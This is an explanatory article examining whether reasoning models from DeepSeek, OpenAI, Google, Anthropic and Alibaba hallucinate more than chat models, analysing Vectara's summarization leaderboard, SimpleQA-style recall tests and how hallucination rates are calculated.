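# Do reasoning models from different AI labs all hallucinate more?

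## Reasoning models and the two ways they make things up

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write a long chain of thought before answering. OpenAI's o1 was the first, in 2024, and DeepSeek, Google, Anthropic and others followed. Many current models can also reason this way in a thinking mode that users can switch off. Reasoning models do far better than ordinary chat models at mathematics and programming, but in early 2025 some of them looked less reliable on facts. Vectara, which sells software for answering questions from documents, reported in *Why does Deepseek-R1 hallucinate so much?* that 14.3% of summaries by DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 contained unsupported material, against 3.9% for the lab's chat model V3. That April, OpenAI (2025) reported that its model o3 gave more false answers than the older o1. Both findings are called "hallucination", although the two tests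 gave the models quite different tasks.

### From chat model to reasoning model

Developers build a chat model in two steps. They first train a base model to predict the next piece of text in a very large collection of documents. In the second step, called post-training, they train the model to imitate example answers and then adjust it using ratings of its own answers. A reasoning model starts from the same kind of base model, or from a finished chat model, and goes through a different kind of post-training.

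The visible product of that training is the reasoning trace, the text a model writes before its final answer. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes an experimental model, R1-Zero, that was instructed only to put its reasoning between one pair of markers and its answer between another. In one trace, the model squares both sides of an equation with nested roots, arrives at a fourth-degree polynomial, breaks off with "Wait, wait", and starts again. Its developers had given it no examples of this. During training, its responses grew to hundreds and then thousands of tokens (word fragments), and its score on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. R1 could not use a search engine or a calculator, so everything in its traces came from the question and from what training had stored in the model. Such a trace may help a model retrieve a fact or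 catch a mistake, but it cannot supply a fact the model never learned.

The long traces came from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a name introduced in *Tulu 3* (2024), a report on training open models. The model attempts a problem, a program checks the final answer, and the attempt earns a fixed reward if the answer is correct and nothing otherwise. For R1-Zero, DeepSeek drew 16 attempts at each question and scored each attempt by subtracting the group's average reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. If 4 of the 16 are right and each right answer earns 1 point, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so a right attempt scores about +1.7 and a wrong one about −0.6. Training then makes whatever led to the right attempts more likely. (DeepSeek added a second reward for using the markers properly.) The correctness check ignores the statements in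 the trace, and an "I don't know" earns the same zero as a wrong answer. Since the problems come from mathematics, programming and logic, the reward also doesn't directly measure whether a summary sticks to its source.

R1 itself went through a longer process, described in *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025). DeepSeek fine-tuned the base model on a small set of readable traces, then ran reinforcement learning on reasoning problems. It then returned to the original base model, fine-tuned it on about 600,000 reasoning examples and 200,000 others, and finished with another round of reinforcement learning on a broader mix of requests. In that last round, a model trained on preferences judged how helpful the general answers were. Training on worked examples and then using reinforcement learning has become the dominant method, according to *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models*,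 a survey by Hu, Gu and colleagues (2026).

In distillation, the cheaper route, developers train a model on reasoning traces written by a stronger model. DeepSeek fine-tuned existing Qwen and Llama models on roughly 800,000 samples prepared with R1. As *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) points out, the distilled models had no reinforcement learning of their own. They learned to continue text as R1 would, and no program rewarded them for correct answers. *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?* (Yao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) therefore sorts reasoning models by training method: fine-tuning on examples followed by reinforcement learning, reinforcement learning alone, or distillation alone. A claim about reasoning models based on a distilled 8-billion-parameter Llama may not apply to o3.

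### Recall errors and unfaithful summaries

A recall error is a false answer to a factual question that the model had to answer from memory. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three tries it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the right date is in autumn. Reasoning models also make recall errors. When asked for the title of Kalai's dissertation, R1 gave a wrong title and a wrong year. Birthdays are hard because they follow no pattern, so a model can only have memorized them. Kalai and colleagues show that if a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, we should expect a base model to get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong.

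The alternative to a recall error, when memory fails, is abstention: declining to answer, or saying "I don't know".

An unfaithful summary contains something that its source text does not support, even though the model has that text to work from and only needs to stick to it. In *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) gave several early systems a BBC article about Zac Goldsmith's selection as a candidate for mayor of London, which mentioned Sadiq Khan as his likely Labour rival. One system's summary called Khan a "former London mayor", which was false as well as unsupported by the article.

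Plenty of unfaithful material is true, however. Vectara gave R1 a two-sentence text stating that the show Weekly Idol is hosted by the comedian Jeong Hyeong-don and the rapper Defconn. R1's summary correctly called it a "South Korean television show", but the text does not mention the country, so the summary is unfaithful. Vectara calls such a detail "benign", a label from *FaithBench* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2024) for clear additions that world knowledge, common sense or logic supports and that a reader would accept or welcome. Bao and colleagues also describe a starker case, in which a summary correctly states that water is odorless but is unfaithful because the passage states that water has a smell.

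People disagree about whether benign additions are faults. Maynez and colleagues thought them acceptable if they made a better summary, and noted that the journalist's summary of the Goldsmith article added the year 2016, which the article never gave. But such additions are a defect for a lawyer who needs to know what a contract contains.

The technical terms are little help here because papers define them differently. Maynez and colleagues would class "South Korean" as an "extrinsic" hallucination because it comes from outside the document. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) reserves "extrinsic" for text that is inconsistent with a model's training data and uses "intrinsic" for anything the input does not support, so under its definitions "South Korean" is intrinsic. It also does not count an outdated answer as a hallucination if the answer matches the model's training data. Most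 closed-book tests, which ask questions without documents or search, would mark that answer wrong.

The distinction matters because a better memory could reduce one kind of error and increase the other. A model that remembers more should make fewer recall errors, but it also has more true details it could add to a summary. R1, for example, had to recall something correctly to add "South Korean". Maynez and colleagues found a hint of this in 2020. Among the systems they tested, those that started from pretrained models had the highest share of outside additions that were factually correct.

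### What the hallucination rate is a percentage of

Results on closed-book questions depend heavily on how a test treats abstention. Wei, Nguyen and colleagues built SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short questions with one undisputed answer each, and graded every response as correct, incorrect or not attempted (*Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, 2024). One question asks which Dutch player scored in open play against Argentina at the 2022 World Cup. "Wout Weghorst" is correct, "Virgil van Dijk" is incorrect, and "I don't know" is not attempted.

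A model that answers 40 of 100 such questions correctly and 45 wrongly, and declines 15, has a hallucination rate of 45% of all questions, 53% of the questions it attempted, or 75% of the questions it didn't answer correctly. For a second model that hardly ever declines, the first two rates would be nearly equal and the third would usually be close to 100%.

| Wrong answers as a share of | Model A: 40 right, 45 wrong, 15 declined | Model B: 48 right, 50 wrong, 2 declined |
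|---|---|---|
| all questions | 45 of 100 = 45% | 50 of 100 = 50% |
| attempts | 45 of 85 = 53% | 50 of 98 = 51% |
| responses that were not correct | 45 of 60 = 75% | 50 of 52 = 96% |

Model B is more accurate than Model A but also gives more wrong answers, because it attempted questions that Model A declined. Of those 13 extra attempts, 8 were right and 5 were wrong. Whether B "hallucinates more" depends on how the rate is calculated. Wrong answers make up a slightly smaller share of B's attempts than of A's, but their share of responses that were not correct is 21 points higher for B.

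Real models show the same pattern. On SimpleQA, Wei and colleagues found that GPT-4o answered 38.2% of questions correctly and 60.8% wrongly, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 28.9% correctly and 36.1% wrongly. Neither is a reasoning model. Most of the gap comes from Claude declining 35% of the questions and GPT-4o declining only 1%.

Published tests use different denominators, often for rates with the same name. *KGHaluBench* (2026), a test built from a database of facts, counts only attempted answers in the denominator of its main rate. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) divides wrong answers by all responses that were not fully correct, including abstentions and partly correct answers. On its 6,000 questions, GPT-5 and Grok 4 were both 39% accurate, with hallucination rates of 81% and 64%. As a share of all questions, their wrong answers come to about 49% and 39%.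 Claude 4.5 Haiku had one of the better hallucination rates, 26%, because it often abstained, but it answered only 16% of the questions correctly and about 22% incorrectly.

How often a model should abstain depends on the penalty for a wrong answer. If a right answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0 and a wrong answer loses *k* points, guessing raises the expected score whenever the chance of being right exceeds *k*/(1 + *k*). With *k* = 1, the penalty Jackson and colleagues use in their main score, the threshold is 50%. With *k* = 9, it is 90%. With no penalty, it is zero, so a model should always guess. Kalai and colleagues argue that most of the benchmarks labs compete on have no penalty and put models that express uncertainty at a disadvantage.

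The hallucination rate is simpler to calculate for summaries, since models seldom refuse to write one. It is the share of summaries with unsupported content. But a single added word can be enough to make a summary count as unfaithful, so length matters. If each sentence independently had a 1% chance of containing an unsupported detail, about 3% of three-sentence summaries and nearly 10% of ten-sentence summaries would be unfaithful.

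### Matched pairs

Testing whether reasoning causes any of this requires matched pairs. A matched pair is either a reasoning model and the closest non-reasoning model from the same lab, or one model with thinking on and off. R1 and V3 are a matched pair, as are o1 and GPT-4o. OpenAI's o3 and o1 are not, because both are reasoning models, so the rise in hallucination from o1 to o3 does not by itself show that reasoning is the cause.

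Even a well-matched pair of reasoning and ordinary models differs in more than reasoning. DeepSeek trained R1 and V3 from the same base model, so R1 is not the finished V3 with reasoning added. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) also describes distilling reasoning habits from an R1-series model into V3 while keeping "control over the output style and length". The two therefore differ in training data and probably in how freely they write, and Vectara suspected that R1 was "overhelping". When one model in a pair is newer, it may also have learned from newer or better text. Sometimes the right comparison model is not available. Yao and colleagues had to compare one model from the Chinese GLM family with an ordinary chat model because the GLM model's developer had not released the base it was built on.

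The stages of R1's training indicate how large such differences can be. Guo and colleagues tested successive versions on SimpleQA, all trained to write reasoning traces. R1-Zero answered 30.3% of the questions correctly, the version fine-tuned on a small set of readable traces answered 17.8%, and the finished R1 answered 30.1%. These models all think before answering, yet their scores differ by as much as 12 points, so thinking may not explain every gap within a pair.

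Yao and colleagues switched thinking on and off in one model, Qwen3-32B, which removes most of these differences because the stored parameters stay the same. But if reasoning training has made a model more likely to guess or embellish, that tendency may persist with thinking off, and the comparison would then miss it. Comparing separate models can detect such an effect, but can't isolate it from the effects of their other differences.

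It is unclear whether the rise holds across labs, and whether recall errors and unfaithful summaries have a common cause. The early reports conflicted. DeepSeek found R1 better than its predecessor on SimpleQA, while OpenAI found more false answers from o3. In January 2026, Hu and colleagues still described the matter as debated for models trained with both examples and reinforcement learning. If recall errors and unfaithful summaries have a common cause, the models whose recall errors rise most should also write the summaries least faithful to their sources, and a change in training that reduces one problem should usually reduce the other. If the causes are separate, a lab could fix either problem without changing the other.

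## DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3 on Vectara's summarization leaderboard

The hallucination rates of 14.3% for R1 and 3.9% for V3 come from a public leaderboard that Vectara has run since 2023. For the leaderboard, language models summarize short texts, and an automatic detector classifies each summary as faithful or unfaithful to its source.

### How the test works

Vectara starts with 1,000 short documents, mostly from a standard collection of CNN and Daily Mail articles, according to its *Hallucination Leaderboard*. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*, by Tamber, Bao and colleagues (2025), several of whom work at Vectara, also lists BBC News and Wikipedia among the sources. It gives a median document length of about 217 words, with a quarter of the documents at 42 words or fewer (two or three sentences).

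Vectara gives every model the same documents and the same prompt, asking it to stick to the passage and write "a concise summary" of the core information. It ran R1 and V3 through DeepSeek's own API. It sets the temperature to 0, which makes a model always choose the most likely next token instead of sampling from several. Each model's hallucination rate comes from a single set of summaries, so the rates don't show how much a score would change if Vectara ran the test again.

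HHEM, Vectara's detector, compares each summary with its source and scores it from 0 (unsupported) to 1 (supported). A summary that scores below 0.5 counts as hallucinated. Vectara treats very short replies as refusals and keeps only the documents that every model summarized. Content filters blocked at least one model on 169 of the 1,000 documents, which left 831 for calculating the hallucination rate.

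HHEM makes many mistakes. Tamber and colleagues compared the open version, HHEM-2.1-Open, with human labels on four collections of summaries. They measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of faithful summaries that the detector passed and the share of unfaithful ones that it caught. Guessing gives 50%. HHEM averaged 65.8% when it judged whole summaries, while GPT-4o reached 77.4% with the better of two prompts. HHEM scored only 52.6% on FaithBench, but that collection consists of articles on which several detectors, including HHEM, had often disagreed. It is unclear how far these figures apply to the leaderboard, because Tamber and colleagues write that it runs on the open version, while the leaderboard's page names the commercial HHEM-2.1.

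An unreliable detector can still rank two models correctly if it makes the same kinds of mistakes on both. The ranking becomes doubtful if one model often does something that the detector flags more readily than other judges would, and this seems to have happened with R1.

### The result of January 2025

Vectara tested R1 shortly after its release and published the result in *DeepSeek-R1 hallucinates more than DeepSeek-V3*. Across 831 documents, HHEM flagged about 119 of R1's summaries (14.3%) and 32 of V3's (3.9%) as hallucinated. The difference is more than seven times its standard error, so chance is not a plausible explanation. Length isn't either, because R1's summaries averaged 77 words and V3's averaged 88, which gave R1 slightly less room for unsupported details.

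Vectara also tried the method from Google's FACTS benchmark, which uses other language models as judges. The judges were GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, and Vectara reported a hallucination rate for each pair of judges.

| Judge | R1 | V3 | Gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| HHEM-2.1 | 14.3% | 3.9% | 10.4 |
| GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4.37% | 2.99% | 1.38 |
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro | 3.09% | 1.99% | 1.10 |
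| Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro | 3.89% | 2.69% | 1.20 |

Vectara stressed that R1 came out worse under every method. That agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because each judge appears in two of the three pairs and all the judges read the same summaries. A gap of 1.1 to 1.4 points is also only about ten summaries in 831. If we treat the two models' summaries as independent samples, the standard error is between 0.8 and 0.9 points, so chance could have produced the gap. A document-by-document comparison would be more sensitive. Judging only by the language models' verdicts, R1 is probably somewhat less faithful than V3, but not alarmingly so.

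HHEM and the other judges disagree mostly about R1. The hallucination rate HHEM measures for V3 is at most twice theirs, while its rate for R1 is three to five times theirs. R1's summaries must therefore contain something that HHEM counts as hallucination and the language-model judges usually do not.

The examples in Vectara's follow-up suggest that R1 adds details missing from the source. One source text reports that police found plants in "an elaborate grow house", and R1's summary called it a cannabis grow house. Another gives the number of cases and deaths from "the disease" as of 14 March, and R1 named the disease as COVID-19. A third mentions the 2011 film *Rio*, which R1 correctly described as animated. Vectara calculated that the added words influenced HHEM's score the most in these cases. Human annotators classed most of the R1 hallucinations they found as benign, in a sample that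 Vectara had chosen from cases where HHEM scored the two models differently.

The test documents make such additions easy because a 40-word extract often leaves out something any informed reader would supply, such as the name of a pandemic.

The better figure for R1, 14.3% or 4%, depends on whether benign additions count as faults. The prompt required the models to stick to the passage, so HHEM's strict count fits that instruction. Vectara, which sells HHEM, concluded that its detector was the better judge. Tamber and colleagues found GPT-4o more accurate on average, but their comparison doesn't settle which figure is better for R1, because the FaithBench part left out summaries whose worst fault was a benign addition.

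### What the 0.5 threshold does to the gap

Vectara also published statistics on the HHEM scores themselves. R1's scores had a mean of 0.82, a median of 0.91 and a standard deviation of 0.23. V3's had a mean of 0.92, a median of 0.93 and a standard deviation of 0.06.

The median scores are almost equal, so a typical R1 summary was about as well supported as a typical V3 summary. The two models differed in their worst summaries. A hallucination rate counts only the summaries that score below the cutoff, so a modest difference in scores can produce a large difference in rates. Suppose two models each write 100 summaries, and 90 of each model's summaries score 0.93. If the remaining ten all score 0.55 for the first model and 0.45 for the second, the models' mean scores differ by only 0.01, but their hallucination rates are 0% and 10%.

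Vectara suspected something like this and suggested that R1 wrote many more borderline summaries than V3, but that doesn't fit its own figures well. If 14.3% of R1's summaries scored 0.25 and the rest scored 0.91, the mean would be 0.82 and the standard deviation 0.23, which are the values Vectara reported. If the flagged summaries had clustered at about 0.45, the standard deviation would be near 0.15, unless the scores above the cutoff varied widely too. So HHEM probably gave many of R1's flagged summaries clearly low scores, and most would still have been flagged if the threshold were slightly lower. However, a low score needn't mean that much of the summary was invented, since the verdict in each of the examples above depends on a word or two.

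The threshold still affects how much worse R1 looks than V3. R1's hallucination rate is nearly four times V3's, but its mean score is only a little more than twice as far from perfect (0.18 short, compared with 0.08).

V3's published figures are inconsistent. Its scores have a mean of 0.92 and a standard deviation of 0.06, so at most 2% of its summaries could have scored below the 0.5 cutoff, whatever the shape of the distribution. (The limit is σ²/(σ² + *d*²), where σ is the standard deviation and *d* is the distance from the mean to the cutoff, here 0.42.) Allowing for rounding raises the limit to 2.4%, but Vectara's hallucination rate for V3 is 3.9%. Vectara may have calculated the statistics on a different set of summaries or used a different cutoff, or one of the numbers may be a mistake. Vectara emphasized that R1's standard deviation was four times V3's, but that ratio is unreliable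 until the mismatch is explained.

### Giving V3 the reasoning traces of R1

R1 differs from V3 in its training and in writing a reasoning trace before it answers, and either could make its summaries less faithful. While reasoning about a passage, a model may bring up things it knows about the subject, and some may end up in the summary. To test this, Vectara put the trace R1 had written for each document into V3's prompt and told V3 to use it in writing a concise summary. In a second variant, Vectara left out R1's traces and added "Let's think step-by-step" to V3's prompt.

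| Who wrote the summary | Thinking before the summary | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|
| R1 | its own trace | 14.3% |
| V3 | none requested | 3.9% |
| V3 | R1's trace, supplied in the prompt | 3.3% |
| V3 | V3's own steps | 1.5% |

V3's hallucination rate stayed about the same after it read R1's traces. The rate fell from 3.9% to 3.3%, a difference of about five summaries in 831, which is too small to count as an improvement. If the traces were full of outside details that a model could hardly avoid repeating, the rate should have risen, and a rise of even a third of the way to R1's rate would have been easy to see. When V3 wrote out its own steps, its rate was 2.4 points lower, a difference of about 20 summaries that is unlikely to be due to chance. Some thinking before the summary therefore seems to have helped, at least in V3.

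This is good evidence that the text of R1's traces was not enough to cause the problem. It is much weaker evidence about R1's training, because V3 wrote the final summary in both variants. V3 may have been better at leaving out claims the passage did not support, even when a trace mentioned them. R1 may also rely more on a trace it has just written than V3 does on one in its prompt, since R1's training rewarded answers that followed from its own thinking.

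Vectara didn't report the reverse test, in which R1 writes summaries without a reasoning trace. If R1's hallucination rate stayed near 14%, the cause would be tendencies it acquired in training that persist whether or not it thinks first. If the rate fell to V3's level, that would mean thinking contributes to R1's hallucinations, even though the same traces are harmless in V3.

In Semafor's *DeepSeek hallucinates alarmingly more than other AI models* (2025), Ofer Mendelevitch, Vectara's head of developer relations, attributed the problem to R1's training. He said that developers who train a model to reason must also "maintain a lot of other capabilities", and that DeepSeek had not done this well enough. He expected the company to fix it soon. His explanation fits the experiment, but Vectara had not trained any models to test it, and more than one part of DeepSeek's training could be responsible.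 Rewards for correct mathematics and code may have made R1 less likely to follow a source closely. The final round of training, which rewarded helpful answers to general requests, may instead have led it to add unrequested context. The second possibility would have little to do with reasoning, since developers train chat models on similar preferences.

### Later releases

DeepSeek released updated versions of V3 on 24 March 2025 (V3-0324) and R1 on 28 May (R1-0528). V3.1 followed in August and can run with thinking on or off. Vectara ran all of them through the original test. The last column below is the number of flagged summaries divided by the amount of text the model wrote, which roughly corrects for length.

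| Model | Kind | Hallucination rate | Average summary (words) | Flagged summaries per 10,000 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V3 | chat | 3.9% | 88.2 | 4.4 |
| R1 | reasoning | 14.3% | 77.1 | 18.5 |
| V3-0324 | chat | 8.0% | 78.9 | 10.1 |
| R1-0528 | reasoning | 7.7% | 138.9 | 5.5 |
| V3.1 | thinking on or off | 5.5% | 78.0 | 7.1 |

The gap nearly vanished after each model's first update. R1-0528 and V3-0324 differ by 0.3 points, or two or three summaries. About three-fifths of the narrowing came from R1 getting better, as Mendelevitch had predicted, and the rest came from V3 getting worse. V3's decline was already visible on Vectara's leaderboard in April 2025, a month before R1-0528 came out.

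V3-0324 is a chat model, and Vectara called it through the same chat endpoint as the original V3, yet its hallucination rate was twice as high. Something other than long reasoning before the answer must have raised it, which weakens the case that long reasoning makes summaries unfaithful. DeepSeek had already distilled some of R1's reasoning habits into the original V3, so more training of a similar kind may be the cause, but this can't be checked from the leaderboard.

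R1-0528 also wrote much longer summaries than the other models. They were 80% longer than the first R1's, which should have given it more chances to add something unsupported, but its hallucination rate was about half as high. Per word written, HHEM flagged it roughly half as often as V3-0324. This doesn't necessarily make it the more careful summarizer, because, as Vectara acknowledges, a model that simply copied the passage would get a perfect score. A 139-word summary can reproduce much of a source that is typically around 217 words long.

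The leaderboard's notes specify the endpoints for V3, V3-0324 and the first R1, but not whether V3.1 had its thinking mode on. V3.1's 5.5% hallucination rate therefore can't be counted as a result for either a reasoning or a non-reasoning model.

In November 2025, Vectara introduced a harder test with longer documents, and most models' hallucination rates rose. R1's rate was above 10%, while that of DeepSeek-V3.2, a later model in the V3 line, was not far above the leader's 3.3%. The earlier gap between R1 and V3 seems to have returned, but this comparison is a poor way to isolate the effect of reasoning. Vectara didn't specify in its announcement whether it tested the January or the May version of R1, but V3.2 is newer than both, so DeepSeek had more time to improve it in ways unrelated to reasoning.

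### How much one lab's models can show

The January 2025 results show that a reasoning model can be much less faithful, by HHEM's strict standard, than a chat model trained from the same base. They don't show how much of the difference is due to reasoning, and the gap varies widely when later releases are included. R1 is 10.4 points worse than V3 and 6.3 points worse than V3-0324. R1-0528 is 3.8 points worse than V3 but 0.3 points better than V3-0324. All four comparisons use one company's models, one set of documents and one detector.

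The two R1 releases also differ by 6.6 points, and the two V3 releases by 4.1 points. Ordinary changes between versions of the same kind of model can therefore move the hallucination rate by about as much as the difference that people attributed to reasoning. A single pair of models can't separate the effect of reasoning from that of other training differences, and collecting more summaries would only reduce the sampling error. Separating the effects would take pairs from labs that train their models in different ways.

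These rates are also weak evidence about recall errors. Vectara calls its summarization test "a good analogue" for how truthful models are overall, which assumes that models with unfaithful summaries also tend to give false answers from memory. The first R1 doesn't obviously fit that assumption, because it wrote less faithful summaries than V3 but answered more SimpleQA questions correctly in DeepSeek's own tests.

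## Gemini, Claude and other labs' models on the same leaderboard

In its follow-up on R1, Vectara also compared reasoning models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba (which develops Qwen) with chat models from the same labs. The reasoning model had the higher hallucination rate in all three pairs, as R1 did against V3. Vectara wrote that reasoning models "often seemed to have higher hallucination rates". By August 2025, Vectara had also tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking off and on, and GPT-5 at minimal and high reasoning effort, the setting that controls how long the model thinks.

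| Little or no thinking | More thinking | Gap (points) | Standard error of the gap | Average summary (words) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Experimental: 1.3% | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking: 1.8% | +0.5 | 0.6 | 60.0 and 73.2 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking off: 4.4% | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking on: 4.5% | +0.1 | 1.0 | 97.8 and 99.9 |
| GPT-4o: 1.5% | o1: 2.4% | +0.9 | 0.7 | 77.8 and 73.0 |
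| Qwen2.5-32B: 3.0% | QwQ-32B-Preview: 16.1% | +13.1 | 1.4 | 67.9 and 201.5 |
| GPT-5, minimal effort: 4.9% | GPT-5, high effort: 1.4% | −3.5 | 0.9 | 83.6 and 96.4 |

With R1 and V3 included, the average gap across six pairs is 3.6 points, but this is weak evidence that reasoning makes summaries less faithful, because R1 and QwQ account for all of it. The other four gaps average −0.5 points, and the median of the six is 0.7.

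### Which gaps chance could explain

If a model's true hallucination rate is *p*, the rate measured on *n* documents has a standard error of √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). For 831 documents, that is 0.39 points for Gemini 2.0 Flash Experimental and 0.46 for its Thinking version. The gap between them has a standard error of √(0.39² + 0.46²), or about 0.6 points. Chance produces a gap of more than two standard errors only about one time in twenty, so a gap of that size is worth taking seriously. The Gemini gap is less than one standard error, and the Claude gap is a tenth of one.

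The gap between GPT-4o and o1 is 1.3 standard errors, and chance alone would produce a gap at least that large nearly one time in five. The other two gaps are too big to dismiss as chance. QwQ is nine standard errors worse than its chat counterpart, and GPT-5 is four standard errors better at high effort than at minimal effort.

As with R1 and V3, a document-by-document comparison would be more sensitive, but it couldn't make the Gemini result convincing. Gemini's two rates correspond to about 11 and 15 flagged summaries. Even if the Thinking version failed on the same 11 documents and four more, chance alone would put all four extra failures on the same model one time in eight, as often as four coin tosses all land the same way. For o1, which had seven or eight more flagged summaries than GPT-4o, a large overlap in the documents they failed on could make the difference convincing.

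Thinking may have an effect even when the gap is within the sampling error. For Claude, the data are compatible with anything from a fall of about 1.9 points to a rise of about 2.1. A rise of 2.1 points would increase the number of unfaithful summaries by nearly half. A test of this size could easily miss that, though it would detect a rise as large as the 10.4 points between V3 and R1.

The published rates do not all fit a total of 831 documents. GPT-4o's rate is 1.5%, but 12 flagged summaries out of 831 would give 1.4% and 13 would give 1.6%. Vectara may have calculated some of the rates on more of the original 1,000 documents. If it used all 1,000, the standard errors would be about 9% smaller, which would not change the conclusion for any of the five pairs.

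### Gemini and Claude

Google released more than one version of Gemini 2.0 Flash, and the size of the gap depends on which one is used as the chat model. The later version, Gemini-2.0-Flash-001, had a hallucination rate of 0.7%, roughly half that of the experimental version. The Thinking version's rate was 1.1 points higher than Flash-001's, a difference of about two standard errors. Reasoning may therefore slightly increase hallucination in Gemini, but even the two chat versions differ by 0.6 points.

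Length may also contribute, since the Thinking version's summaries were 22% longer than the experimental chat version's. If the risk of an unsupported detail grows in proportion to length, the extra length alone would raise the rate from 1.3% to about 1.6%, accounting for more than half of the original gap.

Gemini 2.5 Pro, a later reasoning model, did well on this test at first. Vectara measured a hallucination rate of 1.1% for the March 2025 version, close to the 0.8% for the chat model Gemini 2.0 Pro Experimental. The June version's rate was 2.6%. Both versions are reasoning models, so reasoning alone can't explain the increase. The March version failed to summarize about 5% of the documents and the June version fewer than 1%, which could explain part of the increase if the two rates were calculated on different sets of documents.

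Claude 3.7 Sonnet allows a better-controlled comparison. Vectara used the same model identifier for both runs, and the summaries were almost equally long, so thinking is nearly the only difference between the two entries. However, Vectara doesn't state how many thinking tokens it allowed. A three-sentence passage may also give a model little to think about, so turning thinking on may barely change the summary.

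Comparing the two modes can't reveal a change that reasoning training made to both, so an older model is a useful baseline. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had no thinking mode, had a rate of 4.6%, slightly higher than either result for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Reasoning training therefore didn't noticeably raise the newer model's rate in either mode. The rates for Claude Sonnet 4, Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 were also between 4.2% and 4.8%.

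These figures are several times higher than Gemini's, with or without thinking. On this test, whether the model was Claude or Gemini mattered much more than whether thinking was on. Claude 3 Sonnet, a non-reasoning chat model from 2024, had a hallucination rate of 16.3%, two percentage points above R1's and slightly above QwQ's.

### Qwen and the length of summaries

QwQ-32B-Preview, an early reasoning model from Alibaba, had the largest increase. Its summaries averaged 201.5 words, three times as long as those of Qwen2.5-32B and almost as long as the median document (about 217 words). Tamber and colleagues report that three-quarters of the documents had 424 words or fewer. Even a summary half as long as QwQ's average would be much longer than a 40-word document, so much of it could be material that isn't in the document.

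Length might explain part of the 13-point gap between QwQ and Qwen2.5-32B. Qwen2.5-32B had a 3.0% chance of producing an unfaithful summary in about 68 words. If each additional 68 words had the same independent risk, a summary of QwQ's length would have an 8.6% chance of being unfaithful (1 − 0.97^2.97). That would account for a little over 5 points of the gap. The remaining 7.5 points would need another explanation, such as a greater tendency to add information.

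The preview version of QwQ did not clearly mark where its thinking stopped and its answer began, so some of the extra text may have been thinking that HHEM scored as part of the summary. Reasoning traces naturally contain guesses and background knowledge that the source text doesn't support. If HHEM often scored this thinking, the 16.1% would overstate how unfaithful QwQ's finished summaries were.

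Alibaba's next generation, Qwen3, would have been a better test because users can switch its thinking on and off, but Vectara ran all six sizes of Qwen3 on its leaderboard with thinking off. Their hallucination rates therefore measure how the family performed after Alibaba trained it to think as well as to answer directly, but not how thinking affects a summary.

| Qwen2.5 | Qwen3, thinking off |
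|---|---|
| 0.5B: 25.2% | 0.6B: 3.7% |
| 1.5B: 15.8% | 1.7B: 4.4% |
| 3B: 7.0% | 4B: 2.7% |
| 7B: 2.8% | 8B: 3.0% |
| 14B: 4.2% | 14B: 2.2% |
| 32B: 3.0% | 32B: 2.8% |

(Sizes are in billions of parameters.) The small models improved greatly, while the 32B model stayed about the same. Alibaba changed much more than the reasoning training between the two generations, so the improvement can't be attributed to reasoning. Still, a model that has gone through reasoning training can evidently write faithful summaries with its thinking off. The Qwen3 rates suggest that such training doesn't always leave a model prone to embellishment.

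### OpenAI's reasoning models

OpenAI has 24 entries on the original leaderboard. The nine chat models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4.5, had hallucination rates between 1.2% and 2.2%. The other 15 entries are for reasoning models, some of them the same model at different effort settings, and their rates range from 0.8% to 6.8%. Twelve of the 15 have rates higher than any of the chat models.

OpenAI's reasoning models have usually been less faithful than its chat models on this test. Their results have also varied widely, and the variation follows a pattern.

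| Model | Kind | Hallucination rate | Average summary (words) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | chat | 1.5% | 77.8 |
| GPT-4.1 | chat | 2.0% | 71.9 |
| o1-preview | reasoning | 3.3% | 119.3 |
| o1 | reasoning | 2.4% | 73.0 |
| o3 | reasoning | 6.8% | 77.7 |
| GPT-4o-mini | chat | 1.7% | 76.3 |
| o1-mini | reasoning | 1.4% | 78.3 |
| o3-mini, high effort | reasoning | 0.8% | 79.5 |
| o4-mini, low effort | reasoning | 6.8% | 81.6 |
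| o4-mini, default effort | reasoning | 4.6% | 82.0 |
| o4-mini, high effort | reasoning | 5.1% | 79.2 |

The early reasoning models had hallucination rates close to those of the chat models. o1-mini was slightly more faithful than GPT-4o-mini, and o3-mini at high effort tied for third place on the leaderboard. Rates rose with o3 and o4-mini, which OpenAI released in April 2025. o3's rate was 4.4 points higher than o1's, and o4-mini's was 4.3 points higher than o3-mini's (both at high effort). Each increase is more than four standard errors.

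Length can't explain o3's result, since its summaries were on average within a tenth of a word of GPT-4o's. Reasoning traces can't explain it either, because o1 and o3-mini also produced them. OpenAI must have changed something else between the two generations that made the summaries less faithful. OpenAI also reported that o3 gave more false answers from memory than o1, so both kinds of error increased in the same release.

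The results for o4-mini at different effort settings suggest that thinking is not the cause. Its hallucination rate was highest at low effort, at 6.8%, compared with 4.6% at the default setting and 5.1% at high effort. If longer thinking gave the model more opportunities to bring in outside material, its summaries should have been most faithful at low effort. The difference between low and default is a little under two standard errors, so it may be partly luck, and the difference between default and high is well within the sampling error.

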